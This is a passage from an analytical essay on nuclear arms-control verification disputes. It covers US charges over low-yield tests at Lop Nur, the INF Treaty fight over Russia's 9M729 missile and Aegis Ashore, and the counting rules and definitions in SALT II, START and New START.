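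The charge against Russia depends on the zero-yield standard, because "supercritical" describes the type of reaction and not the size of the explosion. The charge against China would also depend on that standard if the 2020 event was a nuclear test of a few tons or less. A test of several hundred tons would be much harder to defend under any reading of the treaty. Since Yeaw gave no yield, outsiders cannot tell whether the US accusation about June 2020 depends on the zero-yield standard.

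DiNanno claimed that the Chinese military knew its tests were forbidden. If true, this would mean that China accepted the American reading, but he published no evidence for it. Concealment alone would not prove the claim, since a military that considered a test legal might still hide it to protect a weapon design or avoid a political row.

The planned yields of hundreds of tons do not establish the purpose either. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a benign explanation to Michigan Public (2026), that China was checking that its weapons would not go off by accident. In such a test, engineers detonate the explosive in a warhead at one point and expect almost no nuclear yield, but a flawed design can produce far more. An American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. Under the zero-yield standard, an accident like that would still break the ban, though it would not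 be deliberate cheating. Rombach considers 200–400 tons unusually high for a safety test and thinks a new warhead design is more likely, but that yield comes from his doubtful multiplication.

### Why nobody has inspected the site

The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections to resolve cases like this one, but only once it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO's head told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the treaty's negotiators had never meant the monitoring network to work alone, and that they had designed the other tools to cover explosions below 500 tons, "all the way down to zero plus" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd, 2026).

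Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending seismic waves through the ground. A cavity alone would not prove a nuclear test. But if seismologists could first narrow down where the signal came from, a thorough search there that found no cavity would badly weaken the American account.

Some of this could happen without the treaty. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four main nuclear powers to the American test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by 6 October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for such visits. The United States had also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled"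 Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The experiment may help analysts recognise such explosions, although its results may not apply directly to the rock at Lop Nur. On 9 October, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data on the June 2020 event were still inconclusive.

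## The INF Treaty, the 9M729 missile and the Aegis Ashore launchers

The United States accused Russia of building an illegal cruise missile, the 9M729, years before it accused China over Lop Nur. Some of the evidence missing from the case against Russia appeared in the wreckage of a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2025, six years after the end of the INF Treaty, which had banned such missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. When the United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014, Russia denied it and made charges of its own. The most serious concerned Aegis Ashore, a missile-defence system that the United States was about to install in Romania.

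### What the treaty counted as a banned missile

Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile force, records in *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* (2019) that by May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspections ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its national technical means. The parties could still take complaints to a Special Verification Commission, but it had no clear procedure for demanding an inspection, according to *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

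The treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. A new cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", according to the text published by FAS. Short test flights therefore could not prove that a cruise missile was legal. A missile able to fly 2,000 km on a full tank would cover about 500 km on a quarter of the fuel. The treaty did not specify whether "standard design mode" meant a full tank or the owner's usual fuel load.

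The two sides had disagreed about missile range from the start. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the treaty listed the SS-23 ballistic missile for destruction at American insistence, although in the Soviet view it had never flown 500 km.

Under the INF Treaty, a launcher could be fixed or mobile. Once a launcher had "contained or launched" a particular type of ground-launched cruise missile, every launcher of the same type counted as a launcher of that missile.

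The drafters also made an exception for naval and air-launched missiles, which engineers often test on land. A cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" and its owner fired it at a test site, from a fixed launcher used only for tests and visibly different from launchers of ground-based missiles. Satellites could photograph the launcher but could not show how the owner planned to use the missile.

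### Two kinds of test

The United States did not explain its case in public until the end of November 2018. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s. He said Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one, and had finished a full test programme by 2015. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, later quoted a report of at least six flights from the fixed launcher, the longest covering 2,070 km.

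Either kind of test could have looked lawful by itself, the long flights as tests of a naval missile and the short ones as tests of a permitted short-range missile. But if both involved the same missile, both were illegal, because the exception for fixed launchers did not cover a missile meant for use on land, and the treaty did not classify a missile as short-range just because it was tested over a short distance.

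Coats thought Russia had arranged the tests to disguise the missile, and had probably expected its work on legal cruise missiles at the same site to provide cover. He did not explain how American intelligence knew that the two launchers had fired the same missile, although the case depended on this.

European governments gave the finding some support. Podvig noted in *What was so secret?* (2018), a post on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that the Dutch government said it had independently confirmed the violation and that German intelligence had found the American evidence "convincing". Neither published details. The Dutch statement is more useful, because the Germans were assessing what Washington had shown them.

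### What Washington withheld

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces how slowly the accusation emerged:

| Date | What the United States did |
| --- | --- |
| 2008 | Noticed Russian activity that raised concerns, according to press reports |
| Late 2011 | Began mentioning the concerns to members of Congress |
| 2013 | Raised them with Russia |
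| July 2014 | Publicly found a violation, without identifying the missile or giving evidence |
| 2017 | Listed the kinds of information it had given Moscow |
| December 2017 | Publicly named the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Described the two kinds of test |

In the meantime, outsiders had to rely on leaks and guesses. Someone gave the missile's name to Jeffrey Lewis in 2015, according to PONARS Eurasia's *The INF Treaty culprit identified. Now what?* (2017). Two years later, a US Air Force intelligence report listed a ground-launched version of a different missile, the naval 3M-14. The Air Force then issued a new edition without that entry, according to FAS's *NASIC Removes Russian INF-Violating Missile From Report*.

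It is harder to believe that Moscow itself did not know which missile Washington meant. Esin wrote that Washington refused to specify the missile until late 2017, for fear of exposing its source. But according to The Moscow Times (2019), the American side said it had raised the matter more than thirty times and given Russia the dates and coordinates of the tests. Podvig had also heard that the early information described two tests a few days apart, one from each kind of launcher. With a date and a place, Russian officials could have looked up the flights in their own records.

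Podvig argued that Washington could have published in 2014 everything that was later in the Coats statement, and that this would probably have helped. He was right about the outline of the case, because Moscow already knew it. The proof that the two missiles were the same may have been too sensitive to publish, since it could have come from an informant, an intercepted call or telemetry. Without either, the public and many allies had to take the accusation on trust for more than four years.

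### Russia's answer

After Washington named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in November 2018 that it was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a mobile short-range system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian military held a briefing for foreign attachés and journalists near Moscow. American officials stayed away. According to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*, the 9M729 was 53 cm longer than its legal predecessor, the 9M728, and its launcher carried four missiles instead of two. The officers said the extra length held a bigger warhead and a better guidance system. They said the engine and fuel load were the same, so the heavier missile had a slightly shorter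 range, 480 km compared with 490 km for the 9M728.

That is physically reasonable, but the audience could not check it. Esin wrote that visitors saw the missile itself on a stand, but Podvig and the Congressional Research Service mention only its canister. Podvig added that the hosts took no questions. The claim about fuel rested on a cutaway diagram.

Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental missiles, had stayed under the treaty's limit. This seemed to contradict the American account. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile and its launcher* (2019), published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig called on Washington to say plainly whether the general was wrong. He also noted that the statement might be technically true, because the table of tests shown at the briefing left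 out naval missiles. If Moscow had classed the long flights as naval tests, they would not have appeared in it.

Fuel was the other weak point. Esin wrote that the factory fuelled each missile for the range that the treaty allowed and sealed it, and that troops could not add more. This does not rule out a tank that could hold more fuel. Russia did not argue that a partly filled tank was the missile's "standard design mode", though the vague definition would have given that argument some force. Instead, Ryabkov said that the fuel system made it impossible to test the missile with less fuel than its design provided for. Russia's defence therefore depended on the factual claim that the missile could not fly 500 km.

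### Did the United States confuse two missiles?

Podvig raised his most serious objection a month after the display, in *Did the United States just change its theory of INF violation?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2019). American intelligence officials had told the journalist Ankit Panda that the canister and launcher on show had nothing to do with the illegal missile. They said that missile was a road-mobile version of the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile, and was too large for the canister.

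This did not fit what Americans had said before. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, had described a mobile launcher that closely resembled the Iskander's. Other officials had told the analyst Hans Kristensen that the illegal missile was derived from the 9M728. Podvig put the Kalibr's length at about 8 metres and the 9M728's at about 6, so a launcher for a land-based Kalibr should have been easy to tell apart from the 9M728's, but nobody outside government had seen one.

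Podvig suggested that Russia might have fired a Kalibr from the fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for a naval missile, and a short-range 9M729 from the mobile launcher at the same site. American analysts would then have mistaken two lawful programmes for a single programme that broke the treaty. He called this "an extremely steep assumption" and presented it only as a possibility that nobody should rule out while the evidence was secret.

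It was a fair challenge to a link that Coats had not explained. But Moscow should have been able to clear up a mix-up easily. According to Podvig, Russia insisted that the two launchers had fired different missiles, yet Coats said that Russia would not answer questions about the long flights. If those flights were naval tests, a list of them and the missiles involved would have supported Russia's case far better than a canister did, while revealing little that was secret.

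### The missile in Ukraine

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. A second official said Russia had launched 23 of the missiles since 21 August and two in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). An unnamed military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km on 5 October.

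Reuters also examined photographs of debris from the village of Lapaiivka, where an attack that day killed four people. Two fragments bore the marking 9M729. Lewis, who studied the pictures with other analysts, thought the engine and other parts looked as he would expect for that missile. The village is over 600 km from Russian territory, so even without the military source's figure, a missile launched from Russia would have flown more than 480 km. But the report did not give a launch point, and a missile fired from Belarus, which is much closer, might not have flown that far.

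Ukraine had an interest in the story because it wanted Washington to supply Tomahawk cruise missiles. A flight of 1,200 km is two and a half times the range Russia had claimed for the 9M729. Russia had been free to extend that range since the treaty ended, but if the fuel system was as Moscow described it, Russian engineers would have had to add far more fuel or a much more efficient engine without renaming the missile. It is more likely that the missile could always fly that far. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst quoted in TWZ's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), had estimated from its technical features that its range was 1,700 km or more.

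The reports from Ukraine make the mix-up Podvig suggested much less plausible, because they give a long range for the same missile that Russia had called legal. They do not explain the American officials' odd claim about the canister. Either Russia displayed the wrong canister, or those officials were wrong about the missile's size but right about its range.

The evidence now strongly suggests that Russia violated the INF Treaty. If the 9M729 had a range of over 1,000 km before 2019, it almost certainly broke the treaty's terms, and none of Russia's arguments would have made it legal.

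The reason for the breach is less certain. Coats believed that Moscow wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it quietly built missiles to threaten Europe. In *Inspections will not resolve the INF Treaty dispute* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, July 2018), Podvig thought that nobody in Moscow had decided to break the treaty, and blamed poor oversight of the defence industry and overconfidence. Michael Krepon guessed in Arms Control Wonk that the General Staff wanted back what Gorbachev had given away in 1987, and saw a precedent in the false cover story about the Krasnoyarsk radar. He called this account speculative.

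Poor oversight could explain how the programme began, but not the briefing of January 2019. By then the United States had been complaining for almost six years, and Russian leaders could have asked their own engineers how far the missile flew. They had probably been defending a breach they knew about, whatever they first intended.

### The launchers in Romania

Aegis Ashore is a land-based version of the missile defence system on American warships. It fires SM-3 interceptors from the Mk-41 launcher, which on ships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. The interceptors were legal because the treaty exempted missiles developed and tested solely to hit objects above the Earth's surface. But Russia argued that once the United States put the Mk-41 on land, it became a launcher for banned missiles. The Arms Control Association reported this argument in 2014, when it was unclear whether the land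 version would keep the ability to fire Tomahawks.

The State Department replied in December 2017 that the system in Romania had never contained, launched or been tested with such a missile, according to DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017). It also said the system lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk.

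The treaty's text favoured Washington. A Tomahawk fired from a ship was not a ground-launched missile, so the Mk-41's long record at sea did not count. FAS's *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* overstates the rule by treating a launcher as legal until it had fired a banned missile from the ground. The treaty set out what followed once a launcher had done so, but it also banned producing launchers for such missiles. The United States would have broken the treaty by building a launcher to fire Tomahawks from land, even if it never fired one. Russia therefore needed evidence that the Romanian launchers were meant for Tomahawks, and it could point only to what similar launchers did at sea.

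On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California. *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that the missile hit its target after flying more than 500 km. The Pentagon seemed to have bolted the launcher to a trailer. A spokesperson told Janes that the tested system was not the same as Aegis Ashore.

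A few weeks earlier, the test would have been a plain violation of the treaty. It would also have made every Mk-41 "of that type" a launcher of banned missiles. The two governments would have had to argue about whether the Romanian launchers were of that type, because the treaty had no rule for launchers that shared a basic design but differed in software and wiring.

The launch showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, but not that Aegis Ashore had broken the treaty, which depended on what the United States had built and tested before August 2019. The two sides agreed on most of the facts, including that the launchers were in Romania and that ships used similar ones for Tomahawks. They disagreed about whether a potential use was enough for a breach, and on the public evidence it was not. There is no sign that Washington chose the Mk-41 to get around the treaty. It was already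 the standard launcher for the SM-3 at sea.

Arms Control Wonk (2014) argued that Russia had gone public with its charge only because the United States had just accused it. That may be true, but a charge made in retaliation can still have some substance, as the Soviet complaint about the Thule radar did.

### Target missiles and armed drones

One of Russia's two other charges was that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests, such as the Hera, resembled banned missiles. The treaty allowed such rockets for research if they used existing types of booster stage, were used to test something other than themselves, and flew from fixed, above-ground launchers at declared sites. Each side could have no more than 35 of these launchers. A target that tests an interceptor seems to meet the condition that it test something else. Russia would have had to show that the United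 States had broken one of the other conditions, or was secretly using the flights to develop a weapon, and a resemblance showed neither.

The charge about Predator and Reaper drones had more support in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that description. But it measured a cruise missile's range "from the point of launch to the point of impact", which suits a weapon that flies one way better than an aircraft that lands and flies again. Its rules on launchers also did not obviously apply to a runway. The drafters had evidently not been thinking of reusable armed drones, and reading this gap in the text as a ban would have stretched the treaty well beyond its purpose.

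Jacobson and Bradley's *White House Defends Against Russian Counter-Assertions of INF Violation* (2015) reports that an American official answered all three charges point by point in March 2015. Russia was still making them in February 2019, when it demanded that the United States destroy its armed drones and the launchers in Romania, according to Radio Farda's *Russia Demands U.S. Destroy Missile-Defense System In Romania, Military Drones*.

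### Could the two sides have inspected each other?

Many arms control experts wanted a trade in which Americans would examine the 9M729 and Russians would examine Aegis Ashore. In *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*, the former American diplomat Steven Pifer (2018) thought that showing the missile and explaining its features might end the dispute. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that in December 2018 Ryabkov insisted that any inspections take place in both countries.

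Russia offered something close to this in Geneva on 15 January 2019. It would show American experts the missile and its launcher in return for openness about Aegis Ashore and the other systems it had complained about. The United States refused. Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew, and that Russia had to destroy it.

Her objection was too sweeping. Looking at a closed canister would have been useless, but engineers with access to the fuel tank and data on the engine could have estimated the missile's range. They would not have needed much precision to tell 480 km from 2,070 km. The harder problem was knowing whether the missile on show was the one in dispute. Russia could have presented a short-range version, and American officials did claim that it had shown the wrong canister. To guard against that, inspectors would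 have needed to pick missiles at random from units in the field and open them up, which Russia did not offer.

Podvig doubted that even a real inspection would help. He expected the Americans to find confirmation of what they already believed, and the Russians to dispute what "range capability" meant. Russia also had a strong reason not to admit a breach, because it had apparently tested the 9M729 from a standard Iskander-M launcher, and the treaty's rule on launchers would then have banned every Iskander-M launcher it owned. He thought inspections could work only if the two governments agreed beforehand to close the matter, or if Russia admitted the violation and the United States accepted a visible mark distinguishing the illegal launchers from the rest.

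Aegis Ashore would have been easier to inspect, because the United States defended the launchers by saying they lacked certain equipment. Russian experts could have looked for the fire-control hardware and perhaps checked the software. The United States could have installed the equipment after a visit, though, so Russia would have needed regular visits or a physical change to the launchers. FAS also doubted that openness would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object to any missile defences in Europe. But Washington had little to lose by trying. If Russia had turned down a generous offer on the Romanian site, its other arguments would have looked weaker to the European governments that wanted to save the treaty.

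### The end of the treaty and of the moratorium

President Trump had already announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian violation and China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. Esin thought China was the real reason and the 9M729 a pretext. China clearly mattered to the decision, but it cannot explain the accusation, which the Obama administration had made four years earlier while trying to preserve the treaty.

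On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the treaty and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. A Russian resolution in support of the treaty failed in the UN General Assembly that month, by 46 votes to 43 with 78 abstentions. Both countries suspended their obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Putin then promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Putin also offered inspections to show that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russia could inspect the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Washington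 was willing to discuss transparency measures before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended the talks.

Russia dropped its moratorium on 4 August 2025 and, by Ukraine's account, began its main series of 9M729 strikes 17 days later. Podvig took this timing as a sign that the moratorium had been real, although the two launches that Ukraine reported from 2022 are evidence against that interpretation. Russia blamed American deployments for its decision, especially those of the Army's Typhon system in the Philippines and Australia. Typhon is a mobile launcher derived from the Mk-41 that can fire Tomahawks from the ground.

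Moscow also complained about a new American missile, the PrSM, which the US Army had tested in 2021 beyond its original design limit of 499 km. The Army fires it from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that also fires many other rockets. Russia said, correctly, that under the old treaty this test would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the ban. The same rule would have applied to Russia's own Iskanders.

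## Counting rules and agreed definitions in later treaties

The INF Treaty's rule on launchers followed a method used in SALT II in 1979. Its negotiators wanted to limit missiles with several separately aimed warheads, but satellites could not show what was inside a missile's nose. They therefore adopted counting rules, which classified a weapon by what the other side could observe, whatever the weapon carried.

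### One test counts for the whole type

According to the *SALT II Text*, a missile type counted as a multiple-warhead type if it had flown with two or more separately aimed warheads, even if it had also flown with one. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had all flown both ways, so every missile of those types counted as a multiple-warhead missile, including any that carried a single warhead. Similarly, once a launcher had contained or launched a multiple-warhead missile, all launchers of that type counted as multiple-warhead launchers, apart from those for testing and training.

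The United States therefore had to observe a test, which its radars could do, but did not need to know what was in a particular silo. The Soviet Union could not reply that the silo held the single-warhead version.

The negotiators knew that the rule would sometimes give the wrong number. The Soviet Union had about 180 silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine. By the usual account, some 120 held SS-19s and the other 60 held older SS-11s, which could not aim several warheads at separate targets. The silos looked much the same from above, so the two sides agreed to count all of them as launchers of multiple-warhead missiles. SALT II allowed each country 820 such launchers on land, so the SS-11 silos used up about 7% of Moscow's allowance even though they did not belong in the category.

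This was a fair consequence of building silos that looked alike, and the treaty tried to prevent a repeat. If either side built new launchers or significantly altered old ones, the two kinds had to look different from the outside. The drafters also excluded from the count 177 old, partly dismantled American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles.

### Differences that a satellite can see

Bombers were harder to classify because air forces use the same airframe for other jobs. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's work. A missing bomb bay might qualify, unlike a coat of paint. The Soviet Union promised that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it would give such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers it was using as tankers.

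The treaty accepted a weaker test for telling which bombers already in service carried long-range cruise missiles. Those with the missiles only had to look different from those without. The US Air Force met this test by adding a curved fairing to missile-carrying B-52s where the wing joined the fuselage. The fairing did not prevent the Air Force from mounting cruise missiles on its other B-52s, so the rule relied on each side to mark its aircraft honestly.

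The Soviet Tu-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 bomber, fit neither test, so the two sides agreed that it was a different type. They added that this set no precedent for future aircraft.

### Warheads as a unit of account

By the time the two countries signed START in 1991, Moscow had accepted inspections and was willing to hand over data, which made much more detailed rules possible. The US State Department's *Definitions Annex* defines a warhead as "a unit of account" for the treaty's limit of 6,000. The two sides attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. Inspectors could then check that individual missiles carried no more warheads than the number attributed to their type.

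START counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads with which it had flown. Each release manoeuvre counted as a warhead even if the missile released nothing, because a state could have tested a missile that made ten release manoeuvres but released only three warheads. Another rule covered powerful missiles that flew with one small warhead. The number of warheads attributed to such a missile could not be lower than 40% of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested, rounded down. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and a single 150 kg warhead would count as carrying three warheads, since 40% of 1,200 kg is 480 kg and 480 ÷ 150 = 3.2.

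START also settled some older arguments. In 1973, the alarm was over whether new Soviet silos were launchers or control centres. START defined a silo used as a control centre and banned turning one into a launcher. The American visitors to Krasnoyarsk had argued that an unfinished radar was not yet "deployed". But under START, a silo began to count when builders had finished digging and pouring its concrete, or 12 months after digging started, whichever came first.

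### The agreed data base

The treaty included a list of each side's weapons and facilities, which both sides had to update every six months. According to the American analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments agreed on the warhead numbers and throw-weights of existing missiles, while the rest of the list was each side's own declaration. This distinction let a government later question the other's declared figures without being told it had already accepted them.

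The list also revealed two problems that could otherwise have looked like concealment and led to accusations. The Soviet Union had 37 fixed test launchers, but START would allow only 25, so Moscow knew that it had to destroy 12 before the treaty took effect. The American analysts also noticed that the list had swapped the names of two versions of a Soviet bomber, and Washington arranged to tell Moscow about the error.

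### Telemetry without a judgment call

START ended the dispute under SALT II over how much encryption was allowed. It required a state to broadcast all the telemetry from each flight test and banned encryption, jamming, narrow beams and capsules that carried the data to the ground. After the flight, the state had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Unlike SALT II's, START's general ban on concealment omitted the word "deliberate", so an accuser did not have to prove intent.

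An exception allowed each side to encrypt or encapsulate its data on up to 11 flights a year. No more than four of these could be of any one missile type that had flown with a device for releasing several warheads, and a flight that used both methods counted as two. A state that encrypted a twelfth flight would be in breach even if it was not trying to hide anything. The Americans also no longer had to reveal which channels they needed, because they received them all.

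The state conducting the test still decided what its instruments would measure, so it could keep information secret by not measuring it. But a missile's designers need most of the same readings as a foreign analyst, so omitting those readings would have made the test less useful to the designers.

### How new is a new missile?

START replaced SALT II's definition of a new type with wider margins and more exact measurements:

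| Feature | New under SALT II if it changed by | New under START if it changed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of stages | Any amount | Any amount |
| Fuel | A switch between liquid and solid in any stage | A different type in any stage |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
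| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changed by 5% or more |

A missile was new if it differed in at least one of these ways from every type already declared. Throw-weight had caused the trouble over the SS-25, and START's test for it was less prone to false alarms. With the 10% errors assumed earlier, analysts comparing two missiles with equal throw-weight would wrongly see an excess about 36% of the time under SALT II's 5% limit, but about 7% of the time under START's 21% margin. The throw-weight test also required a change in the length of the first stage, which inspectors could check with a tape measure.

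*Annex J. Other Requirements*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains how to measure the length of a missile stage. The length of a solid-fuel first stage ran from the point where the motor case joined the nozzle to the top of the case, so fitting a longer nozzle would not make an old missile count as new. Each side gave lengths of two metres or more to the nearest 10 cm, and shorter ones to the nearest centimetre. A 5% change in an 8-metre first stage is 40 cm, well above the 10 cm rounding.

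For a missile compared with the SS-13, START's throw-weight threshold would have been 726 kg (600 × 1.21). The SS-25's usually quoted figure of 1,000 kg was far above that, but this would have mattered only if the first stage's length had also changed. The launch-weight test is simpler. CSIS's *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)* gives 45.1 tonnes for the SS-25, and published estimates for the SS-13 are around 51 tonnes. If both are right, the SS-25 was about 12% lighter, which would make it a new type under START regardless of its throw-weight.

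The SS-25 would also have failed SALT II's 5% test for launch-weight. The exception for missiles carrying fewer warheads or decoys would not have helped, because removing them from a missile with a throw-weight of 600 kg could not reduce its launch-weight by 6 tonnes. These figures are published estimates, not the declared launch-weights, so they support the American charge but do not settle it. START listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate existing types, which avoided the question.

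The definition also served a different purpose from the one in SALT II. Under SALT II, a state had a reason to pass off a new missile as an old one. START allowed new types but did not let a state increase the number of warheads attributed to an existing type, so a state that wanted more warheads on an old missile had a reason to call it new.

### What the rules got wrong

START's rules deliberately undercounted the warheads on bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight and could carry 16. Fully loaded, these bombers could have carried 3,000 American and 2,880 Soviet warheads, but they counted as 1,500 and 1,440. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. The United States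 favoured this undercounting because slow bombers were less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. An outsider who compared the official total with the number of weapons in storage could easily have suspected cheating even though neither side was breaking the rules.

Engineers can also design up to a numerical limit. START's throw-weight protocol let an existing missile's throw-weight grow by up to 21%. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Bulava has six warheads* (2006) lists a throw-weight of 1,200 kg for the Topol-M, Russia's next mobile missile, which is 20% more than the SS-25's. This may be a coincidence, and the figures are rounded to 50 kg, but an engineer trying to use the full allowance would have arrived at about the same throw-weight.

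New weapons gradually made the definitions out of date. START's rule for counting missiles stored in launch canisters covered only land-based missiles. According to a list from the US Department of Defense, the commission that ran the treaty later had to agree on what data to exchange about submarine missiles in canisters and how to inspect the canisters. It also changed how large a container had to be before inspectors could look inside, to take account of the Topol-M. Its agreements were numbered up to 55. New START, which replaced START, included submarine missiles in its canister rule from the beginning, in the text published by Aspenia Online (2010).

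### The RS-24

In May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile carrying several warheads. It looked much like the Topol-M, which Russia had declared as carrying one warhead. Russian officials described the RS-24 as a new missile, while some American critics called it a Topol-M with more warheads.

Under START, whether Russia could test the RS-24 with several warheads depended on whether the missile was a new type or a Topol-M. Russia could test a new type this way, and the treaty would count the largest number of warheads it had flown with. The first such test of a Topol-M would be a violation, because START banned testing a missile with more warheads than its attributed number. Resemblance to the Topol-M could not settle the question, because START defined a new type by specific differences, such as a launch-weight that differed by 10%, a first stage that was 5% wider, or a throw-weight of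 at least 1,452 kg with a change in the first stage's length.

The public evidence does not show whether the RS-24 met any of these tests. Russia waited to deploy the missile until after START expired in December 2009. Moscow may have doubted its legal case, or it may have wanted to avoid START's limits on mobile missiles and their warheads. New START listed the RS-24 and the Topol-M as separate types, but that does not show that they were different enough to count as separate types under START.

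The RS-24 case was still easier than the SS-25 case in one respect. The two governments had agreed on what made a missile new and how to measure it, so checking the RS-24's dimensions could have settled much of the argument.

### Empty tubes and converted bombers

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not in use, so an empty submarine launch tube still counted. To remove a tube from the total, a country had to eliminate it or convert it so that it could no longer launch a ballistic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes these rules as "far less demanding" than START's and as giving both countries more flexibility.

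The United States used that flexibility to convert 41 B-52H bombers and 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 missile submarines. The Navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted down the hatches. The Air Force removed equipment that the bombers needed to use nuclear weapons. When the treaty's limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared a total of exactly 800.

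Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. It also objected that Washington had reclassified four silos as training silos, a category that Russia said the treaty did not recognise. Adding the converted tubes and aircraft and the four silos back to the US count gives 901, which is 101 over the limit. The United States maintained that the tubes and aircraft could no longer perform their former roles and that it had followed the treaty's procedures.

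The two governments agreed on how many tubes and bombers the Americans had altered, but disagreed about how hard the work had to be to reverse. A tube without a gas generator cannot launch a missile, but a shipyard could presumably install another generator. Russia's worry was technically reasonable, since the United States had kept the submarines and their tubes. But almost any conversion can be undone with enough time and money, and there was no sign that the United States was preparing to undo this one. On the public evidence, this was a dispute over interpretation, and Russia did not have enough evidence to show a violation.

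The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission handled other matters well, such as agreeing each year on how many telemetry recordings the two sides would exchange. But it repeatedly discussed the conversions without resolving the dispute, and it last met in October 2021. Despite the dispute, Russia agreed in early 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. It repeated the complaint as one of its reasons for suspending participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The dispute was still unresolved when the treaty expired in February 2026.

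### The case for leaving things vague

Diplomats sometimes leave a term unclear on purpose because neither side will accept the other's definition. They call this constructive ambiguity, and the SALT talks provide a good argument for it. If Nixon had insisted on defining a heavy missile in 1972, he might not have secured the Interim Agreement, and the SS-19 would then have faced no limit, not even the freeze on launchers. The vague rule on encryption also helped the two sides finish SALT II.

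Negotiators cannot always get precise rules. START could compare throw-weights to the nearest 50 kg because the Soviet Union had agreed to declare them. It would not do so in the 1970s, so better drafting alone could not have produced the same treaty then. A clear rule also does not stop a government that has decided to break it, as the Soviet Union did when it built the Krasnoyarsk radar.

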